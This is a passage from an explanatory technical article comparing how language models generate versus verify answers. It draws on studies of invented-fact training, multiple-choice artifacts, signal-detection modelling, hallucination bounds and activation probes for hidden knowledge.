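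Suppose such a speaker has to name a noble gas and is 90 per cent sure that helium is one, and equally sure that oganesson is. When they believe a gas is a correct answer, they name it 40 per cent of the time if it is helium, but only 1 per cent of the time if it is the more obscure oganesson. Their probability of saying "helium" is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and of saying "oganesson" 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. They are 40 times as likely to say "helium", although they would accept both answers with equal confidence.

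Now ask the speaker for something that is not a noble gas, and suppose that they name each element at the same rate whenever they believe it fits the request. They say "helium" with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and "oganesson" with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Dividing each original probability by the new one gives 9 in both cases, which is also the speaker's odds that the answer is correct, 0.9 / 0.1. In general,

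P(yes) / P(no) ≈ P(answer when asked for a correct one) / P(answer when asked for an incorrect one).

The relationship is exact only if an answer's popularity is the same under both requests, which is hard to check in a real model. A version of the correction that takes less compute divides by the probability of the answer's text with no question in front of it.

These corrections closed some of the gap before any training. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9b prepared responses to instructions such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. The correction that needs less computation raised the correlation between generation and verification from 0.16 to 0.44, and raised the generation score's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect responses from 0.58 to 0.81. On programming problems, the same correction improved the AUROC of a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, but lowered the correlation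 from 0.34 to 0.22.

Rodriguez and colleagues' training method, FLORA, trains generation to follow verification, the reverse of RankAlign, and also uses examples labelled as correct or incorrect. On the programming problems, the correlation in Gemma 4 31B rose to 0.76 and the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.94, and verification did not get worse. Ordinary training on labelled examples raised the AUROC to 0.85 by itself, so part of this improvement came from the labels. For the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, ordinary training did better than FLORA. Rodriguez and colleagues scored a fixed set of responses, so they did not establish that the answers a model would give had improved.

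### Verification before generation

None of these experiments shows how a gap first arises, because researchers rarely know how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues solved this problem by inventing 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine, politics and religion. One invented fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

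The training text contained only statements. After each training pass, the experimenters asked the model to generate an answer to a question such as "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" They also proposed Hoibalbali as the answer and asked both whether it was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model that tends to agree would not score well.

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they learned to generate them. For a time, verification was well above chance while generation was close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but it remained in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed. Developers who watched only the loss would therefore miss the gap.

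Verification also held up better than generation under later training. At several points after the models had learned the invented facts, the experimenters switched their training to about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. Generation of the invented facts collapsed, while verification accuracy declined gradually and then levelled off. It levelled off higher in larger models and in models trained longer on the invented facts before the switch.

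In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in every training sentence about a fact and continued training. The models then generated the new answer and almost never the old one, but in verification they accepted both. The researchers call this a multi-verse state and attribute it to the training text, which contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. Accepting both answers is an error if only one can be true, but some questions have more than one correct answer, as when a disease has two cures.

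These experiments give the clearest evidence that verification can succeed when generation fails completely, much as people may recognise a name they cannot recall. They show less clearly what the models had learned at that stage. The false proposals that Davidson and colleagues describe combine an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model could reject these and accept the true ones if it had learned only that invented names go with other invented names, not which drug treats which disease. Pairing Hoibalbali with an invented disease it does not treat would have tested this. Davidson and colleagues avoided such questions because they thought a claim about two imaginary things had no definite answer.

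### Three levels of exposure

Davidson and colleagues conclude that whether a model can verify or generate a fact depends on how much text about it the model has seen. With too little text, the model can do neither; with somewhat more, it can verify the fact but not generate it; and with enough, it can do both. This could explain why Yuda Song and colleagues had found no gap in Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into a search engine. The models may have seen those facts often enough to both verify and generate them.

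To look for the same pattern in commercial models, the researchers used real events from 2002 to 2024 that receive different amounts of coverage. They asked models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers. They also asked the models to judge whether values were correct, using true values and slightly altered ones, such as an index value that was up to 2 per cent off. The models did better at both tasks for more recent events, and improved earliest on the share index, which has the most coverage. For lottery numbers, they never fully reached the third regime.

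For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80 per cent of true scores and rejected 88 per cent of false ones, a d′ of about 2. If it judges a true and a false score for the same game independently, it will accept only the true one 70 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the false one 2.4 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.12). In the remaining cases it will accept both or neither.

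Verification also looks much better than generation when averaged over all three kinds of event, but the comparison needs the same allowance for guessing that Yoshida and Isa made with their monkeys. If a model generates a share *g* of the answers, judges all of those correctly and guesses about the rest, its verification accuracy will be g + (1 − g)/2. The last column below applies this formula to the figures Davidson and colleagues report.

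| Model | Correct in generation | Correct in verification | Expected in verification from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |

Guessing could account for nearly all of the average difference in the first five models. A gap remains for the basketball games, where the formula predicts 75 per cent and GPT 5.4 scored 84. Guessing also cannot explain the result with invented facts, because it would have left verification at chance. The averages combine facts from all three regimes, so an advantage in one can offset a shortfall in another.

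Subtracting a model's generation score from its verification score can be misleading. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap of the six models by this method, but its verification was worse than chance, as it accepted 49 per cent of true statements and 71 per cent of false ones. Its generation score of zero is also hard to interpret, because it refused to answer most of the questions about less well-covered events. None of the models refused to verify a statement.

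The models also differed in how readily they accepted statements. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each accepted 82 per cent of true statements, but GPT 5.4 accepted 36 per cent of false ones and Gemini only 17 per cent. A test with only true statements would have scored them equally. False statements serve the same purpose here as sham trials in experiments on perception. Giving GPT 5.4 mini more time to reason left its generation almost unchanged, but raised its acceptance of true statements from 71 to 91 per cent and of false ones from 46 to 57 per cent.

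Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state in real data, using the weekly American song chart, where only one song can hold each position in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than another top-ten song. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five weeks. GPT 5.4 confused the correct song more with earlier songs than later ones, as expected if old answers remain acceptable after an update. Gemini 3 Flash confused it about equally with earlier and later songs, which could also happen if the model was just unsure of the date.

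### The same questions with and without options

Language models, even current chatbots that can search the web, usually score higher on forced choice than on free generation. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots questions about the day's BBC news, first with five options and then with none. Over 850 pairs of answers, the chatbots were right 86.9 per cent of the time with options and between 70.2 and 71.1 per cent without them, depending on which of three language models graded the free answers. All three graders agreed on 805 of the 850 free answers, so the grading is unlikely to explain the difference.

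Removing the options lowered the strongest chatbots' scores the least. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 11 percentage points, Grok 4's by 13 and the older GPT-4o mini's by 22, and the ranking did not change. Random guessing can explain only part of the loss. A chatbot that knew 71 per cent of the answers and guessed among five options on the rest would score about 77 per cent, a gain of only 6 points. The options may also have helped the chatbots to rule out wrong answers or find the right article. Because the chatbots could search, their scores do not measure memory alone.

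Giving a model answers to choose from can also make it perform worse. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 60 descriptions of patients' symptoms. The models judged how urgently each patient needed care, on a four-step scale from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Given the same descriptions, they replied in one version with a letter from A to D and in the other with advice in their own words, which two language models then converted to the same scale.

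| Model | Letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 68.3% |

The smallest model did better in free text, while the larger Gemma model did better with multiple-choice options. Both differences were statistically significant, but Qwen's was not. In 14 cases, Gemma 3 4B was right only in free text. Each time, it had chosen option B (see a doctor within a few weeks) when the right answer was C (see a doctor within a day or two).

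Much of this apparent inability to express medical knowledge as a letter came from one particular order of the options. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues assigned the letters to the four recommendations in the 23 other possible orders, the model's accuracy rose to 69.8 per cent, about the same as in free text. The model did not stay with any one letter as the order changed, so it had no general preference for B. Its preference for certain recommendations somehow interacted with the original order. Changing the order made little difference for the two larger models.

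Free text also allowed conditional answers that a letter cannot express, such as advice to go to hospital only if the patient's blood pressure was above a certain level. Gemma 3 12B gave four such answers. The graders counted all four as correct when they had to convert them to a letter, so these answers do not explain why the model did worse in free text.

The effect was much larger in an earlier study of an emergency asthma case, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues summarise. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the right advice every time in free text, but only between 0 and 24 per cent of the time when they had to choose a letter. Two Claude models did no worse when choosing a letter. A wrong choice from a list, like a failure to generate an answer, is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

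### String probabilities and judgments of grammar

Researchers can also compare two measures of a model's grammatical ability. They can take two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Mary is sad" and "Mary are sad", and see which one the model gives the higher probability. This reflects what the model tends to write. Or they can show the model both sentences and ask which is better English, much as linguists ask people for such judgments.

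Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on 1,048 pairs of sentences, both by comparing the probabilities each model gave the two sentences and by asking the model about them in eight different ways. All the models did better than chance with both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and larger models did better when asked.

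Two accurate methods will often agree just because both are usually right. If each were right on 85 per cent of pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 74.5 per cent. Song and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. They found a kappa of only about 0.25, which in this example would mean agreement on about 81 per cent of pairs. The two methods often got different pairs wrong, although both were fairly accurate overall.

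Song and colleagues also used the comparison to test for privileged self-access, meaning that a model has information about its own internal states that it could not get by studying another, similar model. If a model's replies about a sentence draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. A better match alone would not show self-access, because any model resembles itself more than it resembles others. They therefore included pairs of almost identical models, such as two versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

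Song and colleagues found no sign of privileged access. A model's replies predicted a very similar model's probabilities about as well as its own, and the predictions got worse only as the models became less alike. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, led to the same conclusion. These results complicate a finding by Binder and colleagues that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues suggest that differences between those models could have produced the advantage.

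A question about whether a sentence is grammatical concerns English, not the model, so a model could answer it from what it has learned about grammar without consulting its own probabilities, even if it could consult them. The experiment shows that replies to such questions are not reports of the model's own probabilities, but it does not rule out self-access when a question is explicitly about the model.

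String probabilities are also not always the better guide to what a model can do. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models on emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs like this and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

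Every model gave the natural sentence the higher probability more often than chance. In small models, comparing string probabilities was also more accurate than asking the model, but in the three largest Gemma 4 models, forced choice was far more accurate. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise a word unless the conversation already contains emphasis marks, so both sentences are improbable and comparing them is noisy. In forced choice, the marks are already in the question and the model only has to reply with a letter.

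To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual marks with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write. String probabilities still beat chance in every model, but their accuracy fell proportionally more than that of forced choice. Forced choice was significantly better in more than twice as many cases as before. As with the rare names of noble gases, a low probability partly reflected how unusual the text was.

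Pasternak compares string probabilities to a person's production of language and prompted judgments to comprehension, and argues that neither has to be the true measure of what a model knows. On this view, low agreement between them may arise because the model has learned two partly separate skills, each with its own errors, and not because it fails to report something.

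## How much of the gap comes from the format of the test?

A single source of evidence can produce a large gap between recognising an answer and generating it. With a small extension, the one-signal model of human observers also covers language models and predicts how much scores should differ because of the number of possible answers and the response criterion alone.

### One signal, many candidates

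Suppose a model gives every candidate answer a strength. The strengths of wrong answers average 0, those of correct answers average d′, and both follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The variation is between questions and between candidates, because a language model calculates the same scores whenever it processes the same text. In a person, the evidence for the same stimulus varies from trial to trial.

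With two options, the model picks the stronger one. The difference between the two strengths averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so the accuracy is

Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

In free generation, the correct answer has to beat everything else the model might say. Suppose there are *m* candidates and the correct one has strength *x*. Each wrong answer is weaker with probability Φ(x), so all *m* − 1 of them are weaker with probability Φ(x)^(m−1). Averaging over the strengths that the correct answer can have gives

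accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve.

In verification, the model accepts any candidate whose strength exceeds its criterion. If it accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers, the criterion is 2.33, and it accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − Φ(2.33 − d′). The table gives the results for several values of d′.

| d′ | Correct with 2 options | Correct with 4 options | Correct with 1,000 candidates | "Yes" to correct answers, at 1% false alarms |
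|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 55% | 1.7% | 9% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 12% | 37% |
| 3 | 98% | 96% | 41% | 75% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 99% | 76% | 95% |

With a d′ of 1, the model chooses well between two options, but it almost never generates the correct answer when there are 999 wrong candidates. Its criterion for accepting an answer is strict enough to reject 91 per cent of correct answers, yet it would still accept about ten of the 999 wrong ones.

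The clearest real case is when researchers compare the probabilities of given answers without listing them in the question. Hu and Frank (2024) point out in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that this kind of forced choice uses the same distribution as free generation. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the only wrong option 0.01, it passes the forced choice but generates the correct answer in only about 2 out of 100 runs.

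### Gaps that one signal can explain

The one-signal model fits several of the measured gaps. When Davidson and colleagues taught language models invented facts, accuracy at verifying the facts rose well above chance while accuracy at generating them was still close to zero. A d′ of 1 would produce this pattern. With a criterion halfway between the two averages, the language model would judge 69 per cent of proposals correctly.

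It also fits the state in which models generate only the new answer to a question but accept both the old and the new one. Suppose the old answer's average strength is 4, the new one's is 8 and the criterion for accepting an answer is 2. The model then accepts the old answer 98 per cent of the time, but that answer is stronger than the new one only 0.2 per cent of the time.

Gemma-2-2B gave "fruit" for olives but then rejected it, and accepted "mammal" for poodles but rarely gave it. Both disagreements can come from one signal, because generation depends on how strong an answer is relative to its rivals, while verification depends on whether it is strong enough to meet a criterion. "Fruit" could be too weak to meet the criterion but still stronger than its rivals, and "mammal" could meet the criterion but be weaker than a rival such as "dog".

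Chatbots scored higher when Suzgun and colleagues added options to news questions, and guessing explained only part of the gain. But that calculation assumed that a chatbot either has the answer or has no information about it. In the one-signal model, a chatbot can have partial information, which helps more when there are fewer wrong answers to rule out. A d′ of 2.4 gives the chatbots' 86.9 per cent accuracy with five options. It also gives their 71 per cent accuracy without options if there are about 16 wrong answers to rule out, so one signal could account for the whole difference.

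But this fit is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many rivals a free answer has, and if that number can be chosen freely, the one-signal model can match almost any pair of scores in which generation is lower. The model also treats all rivals as equally strong on average, whereas a question about Canada's capital has one tempting wrong answer and thousands of implausible ones.

### Generation errors and classification errors

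Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a link between the two abilities that does not depend on normal curves. They show that if a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, is bad at separating valid statements from errors, it must also generate errors.

The classification test is half valid responses, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half errors, drawn at random from all the plausible wrong responses to a prompt. The classifier is the model's own probability. It counts a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, where K is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. Then

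generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − k/K − δ,

where k is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that is above the threshold and the share of training text that is above it.

A question about someone's birthday, answered in a fixed format, has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so k/K is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 20 per cent of the test statements and δ is close to 0, at least 39.5 per cent of its answers will be wrong.

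The proof considers responses on each side of the threshold:

1. An error above the threshold counts as a classification mistake. Because the test draws its errors evenly from at least K possibilities, each one makes up only a small part of the test. But the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/K, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate.
2. A valid response below the threshold is also a classification mistake. If such responses are common in the training text, a calibrated model must produce low-probability responses about as often. Valid ones can make up at most k/K of its output, because each has a probability of at most 1/K. The rest must be errors.

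The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, but Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to raise error rates further. It also assumes calibration, but only at this one threshold. They argue that ordinary training produces this calibration, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Later training can remove it. A program that answers from a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes an error, but it is badly calibrated.

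If each question has exactly one correct answer among C choices and "I don't know" is not allowed, no calibration is needed. There is then always some threshold for which

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × classification error rate.

The bound only works in one direction, so a model can classify well and still generate poorly. Suppose a model gives the right birthday a probability of 0.3, one wrong date 0.7 and every other date 0. It correctly classifies the right date and 363 of the 364 wrong ones, so its classification error rate is 0.14 per cent. But it generates the wrong date 70 per cent of the time, even though δ is 0. The example also shows that the classification error rate depends on which wrong candidates are tested. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London".

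The theorem also does not cover how a model replies when asked whether a statement is true, or what a probe can recover from its activations. The classifier and generator in the theorem use the same probabilities, so the theorem cannot rule out that another readout uses additional information.

### What a list of options adds and costs

Ordinary multiple-choice tests show the model the options, so it can choose one in ways that have little to do with the answer it would have generated, such as by eliminating the wrong ones. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* why choosing is easier than verifying. A model that can verify each option separately can also choose the correct one, but a model that can only choose relies on the guarantee that one option is right, and may be unable to reject a wrong answer presented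 alone.

In the one-signal model, with a d′ of 2 and a criterion halfway between the averages, a language model judges each of four options correctly 84 per cent of the time. It judges all four correctly only 50 per cent of the time (0.84⁴), but picks the correct one in multiple choice 82 per cent of the time. Chandak and colleagues tested verification on two sets of exam-style questions, giving credit only when a model judged every option correctly. Models scored much lower than in multiple choice, and about the same as when they answered freely.

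Some multiple-choice options give the answer away even without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the list alone. It scored 83 per cent on a version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where chance was 50 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, it scored 41 per cent, where chance was 10 per cent. In one biology question the correct option was much longer than the others, and in a chemistry question it was the only one without a unit. These results don't show that models normally use such clues. Without this training, Qwen3-4B scored 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

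In a multiple-choice calculation problem, a model can work out a wrong value and pick the nearest option. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models 670 atmospheric science problems, first with four options and then without any. Without options, the models had to write a program that calculated the answer. The researchers accepted any result within 20 per cent of the right one, so that near misses would not count against the models. They corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing with (p − ¼) / (1 − ¼), where p is the share of correct answers.

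| Model | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Calculated without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% |

Across six models, a gap of 20 to 39 points remained after the correction. Some of it came from mistakes in the official answers. These lowered the calculated scores more than the multiple-choice scores, because a model can sometimes find the expected option even if that option is wrong. When Ran and colleagues removed the faulty problems, the gap was 12 to 27 points. Often, a model that had calculated a badly wrong value reached the same value in the multiple-choice version and then chose the closest option. The extra burden of writing a program probably explains little of the stronger models' gap, because on a separate set of problems they did about as well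 when they answered in prose.

The correction for guessing also removes less than it seems to, because it counts partial information as full knowledge. Partial information raises a multiple-choice score without being enough to produce the answer. In the one-signal model, a d′ of 1 gives 55 per cent accuracy with four options, which the formula corrects to 40 per cent, but accuracy with 1,000 candidates is 1.7 per cent.

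Picking the nearest value can also lead to a wrong answer. Chandak and colleagues describe a question about the total change in entropy when a gas expands, to which the official answer was 0. Gemma 3 27B calculated about 2.88 joules per kelvin both with and without options. When it had options, it chose 3.2 as the closest instead of reconsidering its calculation, although 0 was on the list.

A forced choice also removes the option of not answering. In free generation, a model can answer "I don't know", and how often it should do so depends on the scoring. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, and a model that follows the rule will withhold many answers that it would get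 right in a forced choice, so its rate of free answers would fall without any change in what it encodes.

### The demands of a judgement prompt

Some tests are hard for reasons unrelated to the ability they are meant to measure. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. A young child may fail a reasoning test because they misunderstand the question or forget part of it. In 2024, Hu and Frank asked whether task demands affect weaker language models more than stronger ones, as they affect younger children more than older ones.

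The researchers made two kinds of comparison in open models of different sizes and at different stages of training. The first compared having a model generate an answer with checking whether it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. One problem stated that a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the version without generation, the model had to give $1.50 for the coat a higher probability than a tempting wrong answer. The second compared measuring the probability of a word or sentence directly with asking the model about it. For example, the researchers looked up the probability of the last word of a passage, or asked the model which word was most likely to come next and looked up the probability of that same word as a reply.

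Language models did worse on the versions with greater demands, but the difference was smaller in larger or more heavily trained models. For generation and forced choice, the one-signal model predicts a similar trend without assuming any extra demands. In the first table, the gap between four options and 1,000 candidates falls from 70 points at a d′ of 2 to 23 points at a d′ of 4. A smaller gap in a stronger language model therefore does not show that it handles the task's demands better.

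The comparison on grammar is more informative. Hu and Frank either compared the probabilities of two sentences or asked the model to reply "1" or "2" for the more grammatical one. Both versions have two options, so the number of options cannot explain a difference in accuracy. Asking gave lower accuracy, so either the question adds noise or the reply draws on different information. However, Hu and Frank used only one wording for each judgement task. In later tests, larger models judged grammar and emphasis better when asked than when researchers compared string probabilities.

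### Recalling a fact and finding a solution

The one-signal model is most plausible for facts that a language model has to recall. Davidson and colleagues distinguish these recall gaps from computational gaps, in which finding a solution takes more work than checking it. They also describe aesthetic gaps, where a model rates a stronger model's writing above its own but cannot write as well.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary because nobody can work it out from general principles. That 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic because a model can get it right by learning a rule. They show that, for a given kind of arbitrary fact, the share of a calibrated model's statements that are false should be about the same as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training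 text. If half of the birthdays appear only once, about half of the birthdays the model generates should be false. There is no similar statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

Checking a proposed solution often produces new evidence about whether it is right, while checking a recalled fact does not, unless the model can look it up. Someone asked for two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 may have no idea where to start, but if offered 89 and 97, they can multiply them. They can then recognise the answer because the proposal let them do a calculation they could not have done without it, not because they already knew the answer and had failed to express it.

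Chandak and colleagues point out that, in general, if a problem has a single correct answer, anyone who can generate it can also verify a proposed answer by comparing the two. Someone who can only verify answers may have to try an enormous number of candidates to find the correct one. When many answers are correct, generating one can be easier than verifying one. For example, you can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two given networks have the same structure can be hard.

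Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's verification helps with its own answers. They had base models generate 128 answers to each question, score them and keep the best. Their gap is

accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers.

On two sets of mathematics problems, medium and large models gained when they reasoned step by step before scoring, but the smallest models did not. Most models did not gain when the task was to retrieve information. We would expect this if checking a calculation, unlike checking a memory, produces new evidence.

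A gain in accuracy does not prove that there is new evidence, though. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60 per cent of runs and each of four wrong answers in 10 per cent. If it always gives its most probable answer instead, its accuracy rises from 60 to 100 per cent without any information beyond the probabilities it already used to generate answers.

A gap on mathematics problems also doesn't have to reflect how hard the problems are in principle. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models trained on their own and each other's solutions without official answers. Their average gap fell by 26 to 40 per cent, and their accuracy rose by a few points. The problems were just as hard as before, so at least part of the original gap came from how the models had learned to solve them.

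### Rankings that one signal cannot produce

The one-signal model makes one prediction that does not depend on the number of options, which is that all readouts must rank the candidates for a question in the same order. A criterion only determines how far down the ranking the language model accepts candidates, and extra options only add candidates to the ranking, so neither can change the order of any two candidates.

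The imaginary model that answered "Toronto" for the capital of Canada breaks this rule, because it ranked "Toronto" above "Ottawa" in generation but below it in verification. If a real model did this reliably, generation and verification could not both depend only on the same strength.

To find such a reversal, researchers have to score the same candidate answers to the same question with both readouts. Comparing different questions is not enough, because "fruit" and "mammal" compete with different candidates. Showing that a model gets different questions right in two formats is not enough either, because the listed wrong options may not be the wrong answers it is likely to give in free generation. The reversal also has to persist when researchers reword the question, because small changes in wording can reverse the ranking of two candidates with nearly equal scores.

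Even a reliable reversal has several ordinary explanations. Generation favours common phrases over equally correct but rarer ones. A verification prompt includes the candidate answer, which may help the model retrieve related facts or carry out a check it could not do before. A model may also misinterpret the prompt or be biased towards one of the replies. In each case, the readouts use partly different information or process it differently.

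None of these explanations involves awareness, and the reversal does not test it. Both readouts in the Canadian example concern the capital of Canada, and neither is a report by the model of what happened while it worked out its answer. A person who was aware of everything they perceived may likewise fail to recall a name and then recognise it in a list.

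## Do probes find answers that the model has but does not give?

Probes probably do find such answers in some cases. A probe can rank correct answers above wrong ones when the model's output does not. But the probe may be detecting something that only tends to accompany correct answers, and researchers who alter the activations that a probe reads have had little success in improving models' answers.

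### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure whether models encode more facts than they express. They needed a definition of knowledge that would apply to a model's outputs and its activations alike, so they defined it as a ranking. Take one question, its correct answers (such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris") and a set of plausible wrong ones, and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that scoring method, is

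K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

K is 1 if every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. It is the AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as failures. It does not depend on a criterion. Because K only compares answers to the same question, a method cannot do well just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

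A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it also uses activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions asking who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, plus one made by always taking the most probable token. Another language model judged which answers were correct. For the 64 per cent of questions where the model had not produced the correct answer as worded in the dataset, the researchers added it to the set.

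The three external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to verify it. The internal score came from a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probe's training data consisted of 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer.

The probe gave the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score, with a difference of 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. These differences are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 per cent. Verification was always the best external score, another sign that these models verify facts better than they generate them.

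For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of all questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The share was 7.2 per cent when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent. These shares are too large to be luck, because the probe put the correct answer first for about one in six of the questions on which the model never generated it, whereas a random ranking with 100 wrong candidates would do so for about one in 100.

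An answer that was never generated may still be possible, however. An answer with a probability of 0.1 per cent per sample would be missing from 1,000 samples 37 per cent of the time.

### Four rankings of the same answers

Gekhman and colleagues give the example of the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B:

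| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | Verification | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
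| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", form eight pairs with the four wrong ones, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. "Volvo" has a higher probability than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" has a higher probability than none, so K is 3/8. In verification, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so K is 1.

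In the model's own outputs, "BMW" scores far above "Volvo Buses" in generation but slightly below it in verification. The one-signal model rules out such a reversal, but the difference in verification is small enough that rewording the question might remove it.

The probe ranks the two correct answers first, but all its scores are below 0.5, so as a yes-no classifier with a criterion of 0.5 it would have rejected every answer. Both correct answers repeat the word "Volvo" from the question, so a preference for repeated words would also have ranked them first. One example cannot show whether the probe was responding to correctness or to repetition.

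### Where the correct answer came from

Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses"; the researchers added it from their dataset, which is based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. In cases like this, the correct answer differs from the other candidates in origin as well as in truth. If Wikidata's names have a recognisable style, such as using a company's full name, a probe could rank the added answer first without any information about who makes the bus.

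The probe's training could have contributed to this. The correct training examples were answers from the model that matched the dataset's wording exactly. The wrong ones came from the same model at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. The probe could therefore have learned to favour the dataset's style, or to reject odd-looking answers.

The probe can't simply have learned to favour answers that the model finds probable. The correct answers in its training data were the model's own first choices, so a probe that had learned this would have ranked "Volvo Buses" near the bottom.

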